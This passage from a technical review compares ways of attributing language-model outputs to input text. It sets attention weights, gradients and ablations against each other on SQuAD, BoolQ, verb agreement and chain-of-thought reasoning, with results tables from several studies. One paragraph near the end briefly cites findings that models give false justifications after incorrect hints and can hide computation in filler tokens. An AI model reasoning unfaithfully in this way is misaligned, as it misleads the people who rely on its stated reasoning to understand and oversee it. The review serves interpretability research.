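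Results on five other models, from GPT-2 Large to Qwen2.5-32B, were similar. Layer-wise Target Propagation had the best combined score in 10 of the 12 model-task pairs. The exceptions were IMDb with Llama-2-7B, where average attention beat it (31.9 against 26.3), and Known 1000 with Qwen3-4B, where DePass beat it (20.5 against 15.8). Average attention beat integrated gradients in 11 pairs and input times gradient in all 12.

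Jantsch and colleagues also varied the weights that divide credit among the queries, keys and values inside the attention heads. In this test on film reviews, the combined score was 38.3 with the default weights, 28.4 when only the values received credit and 6.8 when only the queries and keys did. This suggests that words matter mainly for the information they supply, but that also crediting them for directing attention helps identify the words whose removal changes the answer.

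### Attention and ablation effects on BoolQ

Chlenski and colleagues asked when measurements on an open model can explain a closed one. Their main dataset was BoolQ, in which a model reads a passage and answers "true" or "false" to a question about it. They deleted each sentence of the prompt in turn, including the instructions and the question, which gave 27,516 ablations for 3,270 prompts. They measured a sentence's effect as the change in the log-odds of "true" over "false" when it was deleted.

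To compare two models, they computed r², the squared correlation, over all sentences. It measures how much of the variation in one set of numbers a straight-line relation with the other accounts for. These are the medians over pairs of five open models, four from the Qwen 2.5 family and Llama-3.1-8B:

| Comparison between two models | r² |
|---|---|
| Average attention in both | 0.904 |
| Ablation effects in both | 0.399 |
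| Average attention in one, ablation effects in the other | 0.005 |
| Attention rollout in one, ablation effects in the other | 0.003 |

The two models attended to the same sentences, but removing those sentences often affected the models differently. A signal that perfectly reproduced one model's ablation effects would reach an r² of only about 0.40 with the other's, and the last two rows are low even by that standard.

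All these figures compare different models, whereas Jantsch and colleagues tested each model's signals on that same model. In an appendix, Chlenski and colleagues show a heat-map for the four Qwen models and conclude that attention does not reliably predict ablation effects. Their tables give no figure for attention and ablations in the same model, but the cross-model figures limit what it can be. Two models' attention scores correlate at about 0.95, the square root of 0.904. One model's attention correlates with the other's ablation effects at about 0.07. The highest possible correlation between the other model's own attention and its own effects is then

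0.95 × 0.07 + √((1 − 0.904) × (1 − 0.005)) ≈ 0.38

This corresponds to an r² of 0.14. The calculation is approximate because it treats the two medians as if they came from the same pair of models. Still, using a second model can't be the main reason for the low figure.

Ablations on an open model predicted the effects of ablating text in closed models much better than attention did, with a median r² of 0.40 against 0.001 for average attention. Qwen2.5-14B was most useful on the third of prompts where a single sentence most strongly supported Qwen's own answer. On those prompts, it identified the passage sentence that mattered most to GPT-4o's answer 82 percent of the time, compared with 47 percent on the rest. Choosing the sentence that shared the most words with the question was right 63 percent of the time on the same third, and chance was 29 percent.

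### The size and direction of a change in the hidden state

Chlenski and colleagues also split each ablation effect into two factors. Let z be the final hidden state after rescaling, and v the unembedding vector of "true" minus that of "false". (This v is not the value vector from the earlier formulas.) The log-odds are then z · v. If removing a sentence changes the hidden state to z′, the effect is

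z · v − z′ · v = (z − z′) · v = |z − z′| × |v| × cos θ

where θ is the angle between the change and v. The length of v is the same for every sentence, so only the size of the change and its direction matter.

Suppose v = (2, 0). If removing one sentence changes the hidden state by (0.1, 5), the change has a size of about 5, but its effect on the log-odds is 0.1 × 2 = 0.2. If removing another sentence changes the hidden state by (1, 0), the change is about a fifth as large, but its effect is 1 × 2 = 2, ten times as large. In the BoolQ experiment, most changes were nearly at right angles to v, and the largest cosines were around 0.4.

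The size of the change was much more similar across models (r² = 0.84) than its direction was (0.20). Direction in one model predicted the signed effect in another with an r² of 0.25. Because size is never negative, Chlenski and colleagues compared it with the effect's absolute value instead, which it predicted with an r² of only 0.07.

Direction's advantage over size is also specific to this setting. Deleting an instruction changes the hidden state a lot but the answer very little, which makes size look uninformative. When Chlenski and colleagues included closed models as targets, size had an r² of 0.11 over all sentences but 0.425 over passage sentences alone, while direction's r² fell from 0.26 to 0.18. Size also scored higher than direction when they deleted single words from BoolQ prompts, and on all five of their other test sets.

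Neither factor reduces the number of ablations needed on the model being studied, because computing the change in the hidden state requires running the model without the sentence, and that run already gives the effect. Attention and gradients can be computed without removing any text. The split is useful for explaining why models disagree, or for using an open model to predict a closed one.

Some evidence from within single models suggests that size alone predicts the effect of removal less well than integrated gradients do. Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals*, trained a small module that adds a vector to the hidden state at each position. These edits bring the next-token probabilities of a model given one prompt closer to those it would produce after a different prompt. They then removed single edits and measured how much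 of this shift was lost. In Gemma-4-E4B-it, the median rank correlation with the effect of removal was 0.58 for integrated gradients and 0.36 for the size of the edits. In an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, the figures were 0.68 and 0.53. Each correlation covers only ten edits per text, and Im and colleagues chose five of them for their large integrated gradients scores, which may favour that method. They also removed edits to the hidden state, not text.

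### Why attention can succeed in one test and fail in the other

The main difference between the two studies is probably the sign of the effects. Jantsch and colleagues always measured the probability of the correct answer, so a word that supports that answer has a positive effect. Chlenski and colleagues always measured the log-odds of "true", so when a model answers "false", the sentences that support its answer have negative effects, but the attention on them is still positive.

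In a hypothetical example, two prompts have two sentences each. In both prompts, the model gives one sentence an attention score of 0.8 and the other 0.2, and the sentence scored 0.8 supports the model's answer four times as strongly as the other.

| Model's answer | Attention | Effect on the log-odds of "true" | Effect on the log-odds of the model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 0.8 | 4 | 4 |
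| True | 0.2 | 1 | 1 |
| False | 0.8 | −4 | 4 |
| False | 0.2 | −1 | 1 |
| r² with attention | | 0 | 1 |

The sentence with more attention is the more important one in both prompts, but the correlation between attention and the effect on "true" is zero. Deleting that sentence would weaken the model's answer each time, so attention would get a perfect score on a deletion test.

An appendix to the BoolQ study partly supports this explanation. The median r² of average attention rose from 0.002 to 0.20 when the effects were taken as absolute values, again with closed models among the targets. Some of that comes from the question, which gets the most attention and has the largest effect. On passage sentences alone, average attention had an r² of 0.14, or 0.11 after Chlenski and colleagues controlled for sentence length. Repeating the earlier calculation with 0.20 in place of 0.005 gives a possible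 range of 0.02 to 0.49 for the r² within a single model.

The way attention works also suggests that it should predict the size of an effect better than its sign. *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026), which explains the outputs of a model that reads images and text, argues that attention weights limit how much an image region can add to the model's representation, so removing a region with a lot of attention should tend to have a larger effect. This argument gives no reason to expect the output to move in a particular direction.

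Another possible explanation is that Jantsch and colleagues ranked words within one text, while Chlenski and colleagues computed one correlation over all prompts. Suppose one prompt has two sentences with attention scores of 0.6 and 0.2 and effects of 0.6 and 0.2, and another has two with scores of 0.3 and 0.1 and effects of 6 and 2. Attention ranks the sentences correctly in both prompts, but r² over all four sentences is only 0.02. This seems to matter little on BoolQ, where subtracting each prompt's average raised r² only from 0.002 to 0.004, and the average rank correlation within prompts was −0.04. These figures use the log-odds of "true", so attention could still correctly rank the sentences that support the model's own answer. In the example with two answers, the rank correlation is 1 in one prompt and −1 in the other, which averages to zero.

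The unit of text removed doesn't explain the conflict either. When Chlenski and colleagues deleted single words instead of sentences, the r² of average attention was still 0.002. Ablation effects also agreed much less between models for single words than for sentences (0.17 instead of 0.45, over all pairs of models), which makes single-word effects harder to predict from another model by any method.

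More importantly, a SQuAD answer is a word or two from the passage, so the model has to find and copy those words. Attention shows this well, because a head usually has to attend to a word to copy it. In BoolQ, by contrast, some sentences can support "true" and others "false", and a model may attend to both before it answers. A "false" answer may also depend on something the passage doesn't mention, in which case no sentence stands out in a leave-one-out test.

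If the type of task determines how well attention does, attention should do worse on yes-or-no questions even in a deletion test. Huang and Chan's deletion test on Llama-3.1-8B is consistent with this, since removing the words with the most last-layer attention flipped barely more BoolQ answers than removing random words. In the tests on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, average attention also had a much smaller lead over random rankings on IMDb than on SQuAD. But average attention won on IMDb with Llama-2, so the type of task alone doesn't determine the result. Cohen-Wang and colleagues, who developed AT2, also mention earlier tests where average attention came close to surrogates fitted to ablations for some models but not for others.

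Deletion tests and correlations also measure different things. A method can do well on a deletion test by finding the two or three words that contain the answer, even if it orders the rest of the passage badly, whereas a correlation takes every sentence into account. Jantsch and colleagues saw a similar contrast when they compared their method's scores for attention heads with activation patching results. The rank correlation was 0.39 over all 1,024 heads, but 0.905 among the heads with a real effect. About 900 heads had almost no effect, so their order was mostly noise.

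Average attention is therefore a reasonable shortcut for finding the words behind an answer copied from a text. For a judgement such as "true" or "positive", it may help identify sentences worth testing, but determining which answer a sentence favours requires a method with signed scores or the ablation itself.

### Tests with known evidence

The verb-agreement test by Arras and colleagues checks whether a verb's subject is among the two highest-scoring tokens, without removing any text. They also tried a measure that uses only the signs of the scores. It counts a token as correct if it belongs to the subject and has a positive score, or lies outside the subject and has a score of zero or below.

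| Method | GPT-2 XL, subject in top two | GPT-2 XL, correct signs | Llama-3.2-3B, subject in top two | Llama-3.2-3B, correct signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALTI-Logit | 0.885 | 0.320 | 0.614 | 0.297 |
| CP-LRP | 0.823 | 0.392 | 0.747 | 0.231 |
| AttnLRP | 0.779 | 0.384 | 0.885 | 0.326 |
| Input times gradient | 0.321 | 0.608 | 0.377 | 0.514 |
| Random scores | 0.277 | 0.501 | 0.241 | 0.501 |

The best method depends on the model, as the earlier results showed. Arras and colleagues noticed that on Llama, ALTI-Logit also gave high scores to the special start-of-text token. If this happens often, that token takes one of the top two places and lowers the method's score.

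The measure based on signs almost reverses the ranking of the methods. Input times gradient comes first, although it is close to chance, and the better methods do worse than random scores. Arras and colleagues conclude that the measure wrongly assumes that words outside the subject must have negative scores. An adjective or a determiner may also help a model recognise a plural.

The labels for the known evidence also have to be correct. An earlier benchmark of this kind treated the first subject in each sentence as the correct one, even if it belonged to a different verb. On a measure of how high the subject ranks, ALTI-Logit scored about 0.60 on GPT-2 small with those labels and 0.81 with corrected ones.

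This test can't show how well the scores predict the effect of removing other words, and it did not include attention weights. Its results therefore complement the two comparisons based on removal but can't be used to choose between them. The table lists the main results and the measure used for each. "Across models" means that the signal comes from one model and the ablation effects from another.

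| Signal | Task | Measure | Result | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer-wise Target Propagation | SQuAD, Llama-3.1-8B | Recovery minus disruption | 74.8 | Jantsch and colleagues |
| Average attention | SQuAD, Llama-3.1-8B | Recovery minus disruption | 72.4 | Jantsch and colleagues |
| Integrated gradients | SQuAD, Llama-3.1-8B | Recovery minus disruption | 61.6 | Jantsch and colleagues |
| Attention rollout | SQuAD, Llama-3.1-8B | Recovery minus disruption | 28.9 | Jantsch and colleagues |
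| Gradient | SQuAD, Llama-3.1-8B | Recovery minus disruption | −3.3 | Jantsch and colleagues |
| Layer-wise Target Propagation | IMDb, Llama-3.1-8B | Recovery minus disruption | 30.2 | Jantsch and colleagues |
| Average attention | IMDb, Llama-3.1-8B | Recovery minus disruption | 11.5 | Jantsch and colleagues |
| Average attention | BoolQ, across models | r² with signed effects | 0.005 | Chlenski and colleagues |
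| Average attention | BoolQ, across models | r² with absolute effects | 0.20 | Chlenski and colleagues |
| Direction of hidden-state change | BoolQ, across models | r² with signed effects | 0.25 | Chlenski and colleagues |
| Size of hidden-state change | BoolQ, across models | r² with absolute effects | 0.07 | Chlenski and colleagues |
| Size of hidden-state change | BoolQ, passage sentences only, across models | r² with absolute effects | 0.425 | Chlenski and colleagues |
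| Another model's ablations | BoolQ, across models | r² with signed effects | 0.40 | Chlenski and colleagues |
| Integrated gradients | Removing hidden-state edits, Gemma and DeepSeek | Median rank correlation with effects | 0.58 and 0.68 | Im and colleagues |
| ALTI-Logit | Verb agreement, GPT-2 XL | Subject among top two tokens | 0.885 | Arras and colleagues |
| AttnLRP | Verb agreement, Llama-3.2-3B | Subject among top two tokens | 0.885 | Arras and colleagues |

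## Whether attention tracks the steps of a model's reasoning

Many language models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. While writing, a model takes in its earlier sentences through attention, so attention weights look like a natural record of which step led to which. AT2, which learns a coefficient for each head, did well at predicting the effects of removing parts of such text. But the statement that attention tracks reasoning can mean three different things:

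- **Correlation:** attention is higher on the steps that matter, or differs between right and wrong answers.
- **Influence:** changing the attention weights changes the answer or the reasoning that follows.
- **Sufficiency:** where the model attended accounts for the answer.

A correlation between attention and the steps of a model's reasoning may not be causal, as Kadem and Zheng stress. Intervening on attention can change an answer without revealing how the model normally reaches it.

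### Attention and the importance of written steps

In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) compared three measures of how much a sentence matters in written reasoning. They used the reasoning model DeepSeek R1-Distill-Qwen-14B and ten difficult mathematics problems. For each problem, they took one correct and one incorrect solution. The solutions averaged 144 sentences.

The first measure, resampling, doesn't look inside the model. The model continues 100 times from just before a sentence and 100 times from just after it. Of the continuations that start before the sentence, Bogdan and colleagues keep those in which the model wrote something with a different meaning. The sentence's importance is then

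importance = D(answers with a different sentence, answers with the original sentence)

where D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The same runs also show how much a sentence raises or lowers the chance that a particular later sentence appears.

For the second measure, Bogdan and colleagues calculated the average attention each sentence received, in each head, from sentences at least four places later. Some heads, which they call receiver heads, concentrated on a few sentences. These heads were fairly consistent across problems and tended to attend to the same sentences. The average correlation between them was 0.60, but it was already 0.45 between randomly chosen heads.

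For the third measure, they blocked attention to one sentence in every layer and head, kept the text fixed, and measured how much the model's token predictions changed in each later sentence.

In one problem, the model must find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first multiplies five digits by four and gets 20, which is wrong because the leading 6 needs only three binary digits. Sentence 13 of its reasoning introduces the idea of converting the number to decimal instead, which leads to the correct answer, 19. In resampling, the chance of a correct answer falls before this sentence and rises sharply at it. Attention suppression reveals other links, such as one from the sentence that first notes that 20 may be wrong to the one that later gives 19.

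The three measures agreed only weakly. The table gives the average rank correlation within a solution:

| Measures compared | Correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Receiver-head attention and resampling | 0.22 | 0.17 to 0.30 |
| Receiver-head attention and suppression | 0.19 | 0.10 to 0.28 |
| Resampling and suppression, all pairs of sentences | 0.20 | 0.12 to 0.27 |
| Resampling and suppression, pairs fewer than five sentences apart | 0.34 | 0.27 to 0.40 |

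The correlation between attention and resampling was positive in 18 of the 20 solutions, so the relationship is probably real, but it is too weak to identify the important sentences reliably. Over all pairs, though, resampling and suppression agreed no better with each other, so attention is not necessarily the faulty measure. Resampling is noisy and includes indirect effects, since a different sentence can change everything the model writes afterwards, while suppression aims to isolate direct effects.

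Attention and resampling also agree on some types of sentence but not others. Sentences that plan or reconsider an approach received a lot of attention from receiver heads and had large effects in resampling, while calculations scored low on both. Sentences that check earlier work also received a lot of attention but had little effect on the final answer. This may well be because a check that confirms a result doesn't change it.

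A sentence's position also affects its attention score. Later sentences compete with more text, which lowers their scores, but they are closer on average to the text that follows, which raises the scores. Bogdan and colleagues found no sign that the position effect invalidated their results, but they corrected for it only by leaving out nearby sentences.

### Attention to false claims

*Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase* (Nguyen and Salim, 2026) found a correlation between attention and errors. It tested ten models on statements of the form "I believe that X", followed by "Do I believe that X?" The right answer is always yes, even if X is false, but models often said no because they judged whether X was true instead of whether the user believed it.

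For questions that contained a false claim, Nguyen and Salim measured the share of the last prompt token's attention that went to the claim, averaged over all heads and layers. In all ten models, the share was higher on questions the model answered wrongly, and the difference was significant in nine. The share was 0.071 for wrong answers and 0.038 for right ones in Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B, but about 0.015 for both in Llama 3.2 3B. Longer claims receive more attention, but the difference remained significant in the same nine models after a correction for length.

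Several explanations fit this result equally well:

- Attention to the claim causes the model to check whether it is true, which leads to the wrong answer.
- Earlier layers have already treated the question as a request for a fact-check, and attention to the claim is a consequence.
- Some claims are more familiar or more obviously false, which both attracts attention and prompts the model to correct them.
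- The model attends less to something else, such as the words "Do I believe". Since attention weights sum to 1, the claim's share then rises.
- The extra attention comes from heads that have no effect on the answer.

Nguyen and Salim's other experiments suggest that fact-checking itself causes errors. For verbs such as "believe" and "think", telling the models not to check facts raised accuracy on false claims from 48.3 to 80.7 percent. This result supports the first two explanations about equally, because it doesn't show whether attention starts the fact-checking or follows from it.

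Attention and behaviour can also be uncorrelated. *Relational Intervention During Functional Collapse in Large Language Models* reports that two of its inserted texts received similar attention, 0.466 and 0.427, but only the one with less attention changed what the model did. Both figures are averages over the heads of one layer, so they could hide differences between heads.

### Changing where a model attends

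Nguyen and Salim also tested whether attention to the claim affects the answer. While a model generated its answer, they subtracted a constant from its attention scores for the claim's tokens before the softmax. They chose the constant using a separate set of questions.

In Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy on false claims rose from 59 to 71 percent. The model remained nearly as good at saying whether a claim was true, so the intervention did not simply make it say yes more often. Attention to the claim therefore influenced this model's answers. In eight of the other nine models, average accuracy changed by at most 1 percentage point, and in Llama 3.2 3B it fell by 2.4 points.

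A strong correlation between attention and correctness did not predict a strong effect from the intervention. Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B had the largest relative difference in attention between wrong and right answers, but its accuracy only went from 64.7 to 64.4 percent. This doesn't prove that the original correlation was accidental, because Nguyen and Salim had measured attention from the last token of the prompt, while the intervention affected only the tokens the model wrote afterwards. By then the hidden states of the prompt already contained information about the claim.

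A clearer case of influence concerns when a model stops reasoning. Reasoning models write a marker before they answer, and some methods save computation by inserting this marker early. Koh, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *‹/think› Doesn't Stop Reasoning*, found that models sometimes continue reasoning after the inserted marker and later write a second one.

They increased attention to the inserted marker by adding a constant to its attention scores. On 500 mathematics problems, this reduced how often a 14-billion-parameter model wrote a second marker, from 19.8 to about 5 percent. Increasing attention to the opening marker, or to tokens shortly before the inserted one, did not have the same effect. Overall accuracy stayed at about 87 percent, but it fell from 91.9 to 79.8 percent on the 99 problems where the model had originally continued reasoning, so some of the extra reasoning had probably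 been useful. Attention to the marker evidently helps determine whether the model continues reasoning, but the experiment shows little about how it solves a problem.

*Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* increased attention to articles, prepositions and punctuation in four language models with up to 3.2 billion parameters, which had much weaker effects. If these tokens help a model carry information across a sentence, more attention to them should improve its use of earlier text.

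Average attention to these words rose by 16 to 24 percent in relative terms, for example from 0.0113 to 0.0131 in OPT-1.3B. GPT-2 and LLaMA-3.2-1B showed no significant improvement. LLaMA-3.2-3B did worse, though that result comes from only two runs. OPT-1.3B improved by an average of 1.6 percentage points at distances of 10 to 30 tokens and got worse by 0.3 points at 40 to 90.

The paper concludes that such words matter through the information in their hidden states, not through the attention they receive. The experiment is too limited to establish this. It confirmed the increase in attention only at a distance of five tokens, so attention may have changed less at the longer distances. It also ran base models on ordinary text, so it tested whether attention influences predictions in general, not whether attention guides written reasoning.

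The same paper argues that the rate at which attention falls with distance doesn't predict how well a model retrieves facts, but its comparison between models suggests that it does. From 5 to 80 tokens, attention fell by 82 percent in OPT-1.3B, 90 percent in LLaMA-3.2-1B and 92 percent in GPT-2. At 80 tokens, these models ranked the right name above three distractors in 84, 58.5 and 10 percent of trials, respectively, so retrieval was better where attention had fallen less. Within OPT and LLaMA, though, retrieval improved with distance while attention fell. Neither pattern settles the question, because the models differ in size and the spacing between facts changed along with the distance.

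When Bogdan and colleagues switched off 512 receiver heads in a model with 1,920 heads, accuracy fell from 64.1 to 27.7 percent. It fell to 37.3 percent when they switched off the same number of other heads in each layer. Receiver heads thus seem more important than others for solving these problems. But switching off a head also removes the information in its value vectors, so the experiment doesn't isolate the role of its attention pattern.

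Blocking all attention to a sentence has a similar limitation. It removes the model's direct access to the sentence, so a large effect shows that the sentence mattered, but not that the original attention weight measures how much. The model may also respond to the unusual input, as Bogdan and colleagues acknowledge.

### Predicting the effect of removing a step

If attention accounted for how one step depends on another, zeroing the attention to a step should predict the effect of deleting that step. Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) tried zeroing attention in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, as a less compute-intensive alternative to their main method.

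The main method, AttriCoT, deletes one step at a time from the text and measures the change in the log probability of every later step. It doesn't use attention weights, and it needs one forward pass for each step it removes. Wei and colleagues call the results local because they explain one particular text, whereas resampling compares many texts the model could have written.

The attention version needs only one full forward pass. In a single layer, it sets the attention weights on a step's tokens to zero in every head and rescales the remaining weights, as in the removal formula for a single head. It then passes the result through that layer's feed-forward block and the unembedding matrix, skipping any later layers.

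The shortcut has two important omissions. First, it keeps the keys and values of later steps unchanged, although they already contain information from the removed step. Suppose step 2 calculates a number and step 3 uses it. When the model writes step 4, a head may take the number from step 3, so zeroing attention to step 2 leaves much of step 2's influence in place. Second, the shortcut changes attention in only one layer and leaves out the processing in the layers above it.

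Wei and colleagues compared the methods by deleting up to 20 percent of the preceding steps, starting with those each method ranked highest, and measuring how much a later step's log probability fell. The table gives the area under the resulting curve on GSM8K, a set of mathematics questions. Higher values are better. "DS" marks models trained on reasoning generated by a DeepSeek model.

| Method | DS-Llama-8B | DS-Qwen-14B | DS-Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
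|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttriCoT | 231.0 | 216.7 | 138.6 | 166.6 |
| Deletion with the *Thought Anchors* measure | 195.6 | 181.8 | 123.4 | 161.3 |
| Best ranking by a prompted language model | 135.8 | 153.5 | 62.1 | 72.1 |
| Zero attention in one layer | 107.1 | 87.4 | 65.7 | 58.3 |
| Zero attention, with additional training | 101.4 | 111.4 | 61.9 | 56.0 |

Without additional training, the attention method scored between about a third and a half as high as AttriCoT, even with the best of five layers chosen for each model. In DS-Qwen3-8B, the score ranged from 31.5 to 65.7 depending on the layer. Asking a language model to rank the steps usually worked better, though it took more computation.

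The test favours AttriCoT because both delete steps from the text. Even so, the results are clear evidence against using this approximation to find the steps that matter. They are weaker evidence against attention in general, because the approximation omits indirect routes through other steps and layers. Wei and colleagues also didn't compare blocking attention in every layer, because they used the version of *Thought Anchors* that deletes sentences.

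### Whether ideal attention is enough

In *Beyond Visual Memory*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested how far better attention alone could improve answers about images. They studied models that generate a series of vectors, called latent tokens, before answering. Researchers had assumed that these vectors store visual information for the model to use later.

Guo and colleagues studied "gained" cases, questions that a model answered correctly with latent tokens but incorrectly without them. They removed the latent tokens and changed how the model distributed its attention over the image while answering, keeping the total attention to the image fixed. One condition copied the attention pattern from the latent tokens. Another concentrated attention just as strongly on random locations, and an ideal condition directed it to the regions with the relevant evidence. The table shows the percentage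 of gained cases that each change recovered.

| Model | Cases | Copied attention | Random locations | Ideal attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MVH-SFT | 45 | 47 | 42 | 60 |
| MVH-RL | 18 | 39 | 33 | 56 |
| ILVR-Stage1 | 78 | 36 | 33 | 49 |

Changing attention changed many answers, but the copied pattern did not reliably do better than attention concentrated on random locations. The differences of 3 to 6 percentage points were all within statistical error. The model had originally answered all of these questions wrong, so any disturbance that changed its answers would correct some of them, and guessing would be right about 25 percent of the time. The success of random locations is therefore weak evidence that concentrating attention helps in itself.

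Ideal attention did better than guessing, so attending to the right region helped. It still failed to recover 40 to 51 percent of the cases, so some of the benefit of latent tokens must come from something this intervention didn't reproduce. Keeping only the markers before and after the latent tokens recovered 78 to 100 percent of gained cases for these models across four benchmarks. The markers may act partly through attention, but they can also change the hidden states and the form of the answer. The attention intervention covered only selected layers and the answer tokens, so attention might explain more than 60 percent of the cases.

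### Computation inside a single step

Even a perfect record of attention between written steps would not show how the model used the information. Suppose a text contains the sentences "There are 3 rows" and "Each row has 4 apples", and the model continues with "The total is". One model might multiply the numbers and write 12, while another might add them and write 7. Both could give the same attention weights to the two earlier sentences. The models would differ in their value vectors and in what their feed-forward blocks do with them.

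Sentence-level scores also average over tokens, layers and often heads. A model runs through all its layers for each token it writes, and information can move between tokens of the same sentence. Average attention from one sentence to another does not show the order of these operations. Methods based on feature interactions explain why a head attends to a particular token, but not what later layers calculate from it.

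The written steps may not match the model's computation either. Wei and colleagues cite studies in which models constructed false justifications after receiving incorrect hints. Guo and colleagues cite work by Pfau and colleagues showing that transformers can use meaningless filler tokens for hidden computation. In such cases, attention to a sentence could be important because of information the model stored at the sentence's tokens, even if the words don't express it.

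Deleting or resampling sentences has the same limitation, because it also treats each step as a single unit. Wei and colleagues explicitly leave the model's internal reasoning out of their analysis. Hidden states offer a closer view of it. Bogdan and colleagues trained a linear probe on the last layer's hidden states to recognise a sentence's function, such as planning or calculation, and it achieved an average F1 score of 0.71. The probe can recognise that a sentence contains a calculation, but it doesn't show how the model performed it.

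In the apples example, changing the 3 to a 5 would distinguish the two models, since one would now output 20 and the other 9. Layer-by-layer activation patching could then help locate where the result first affects the answer.
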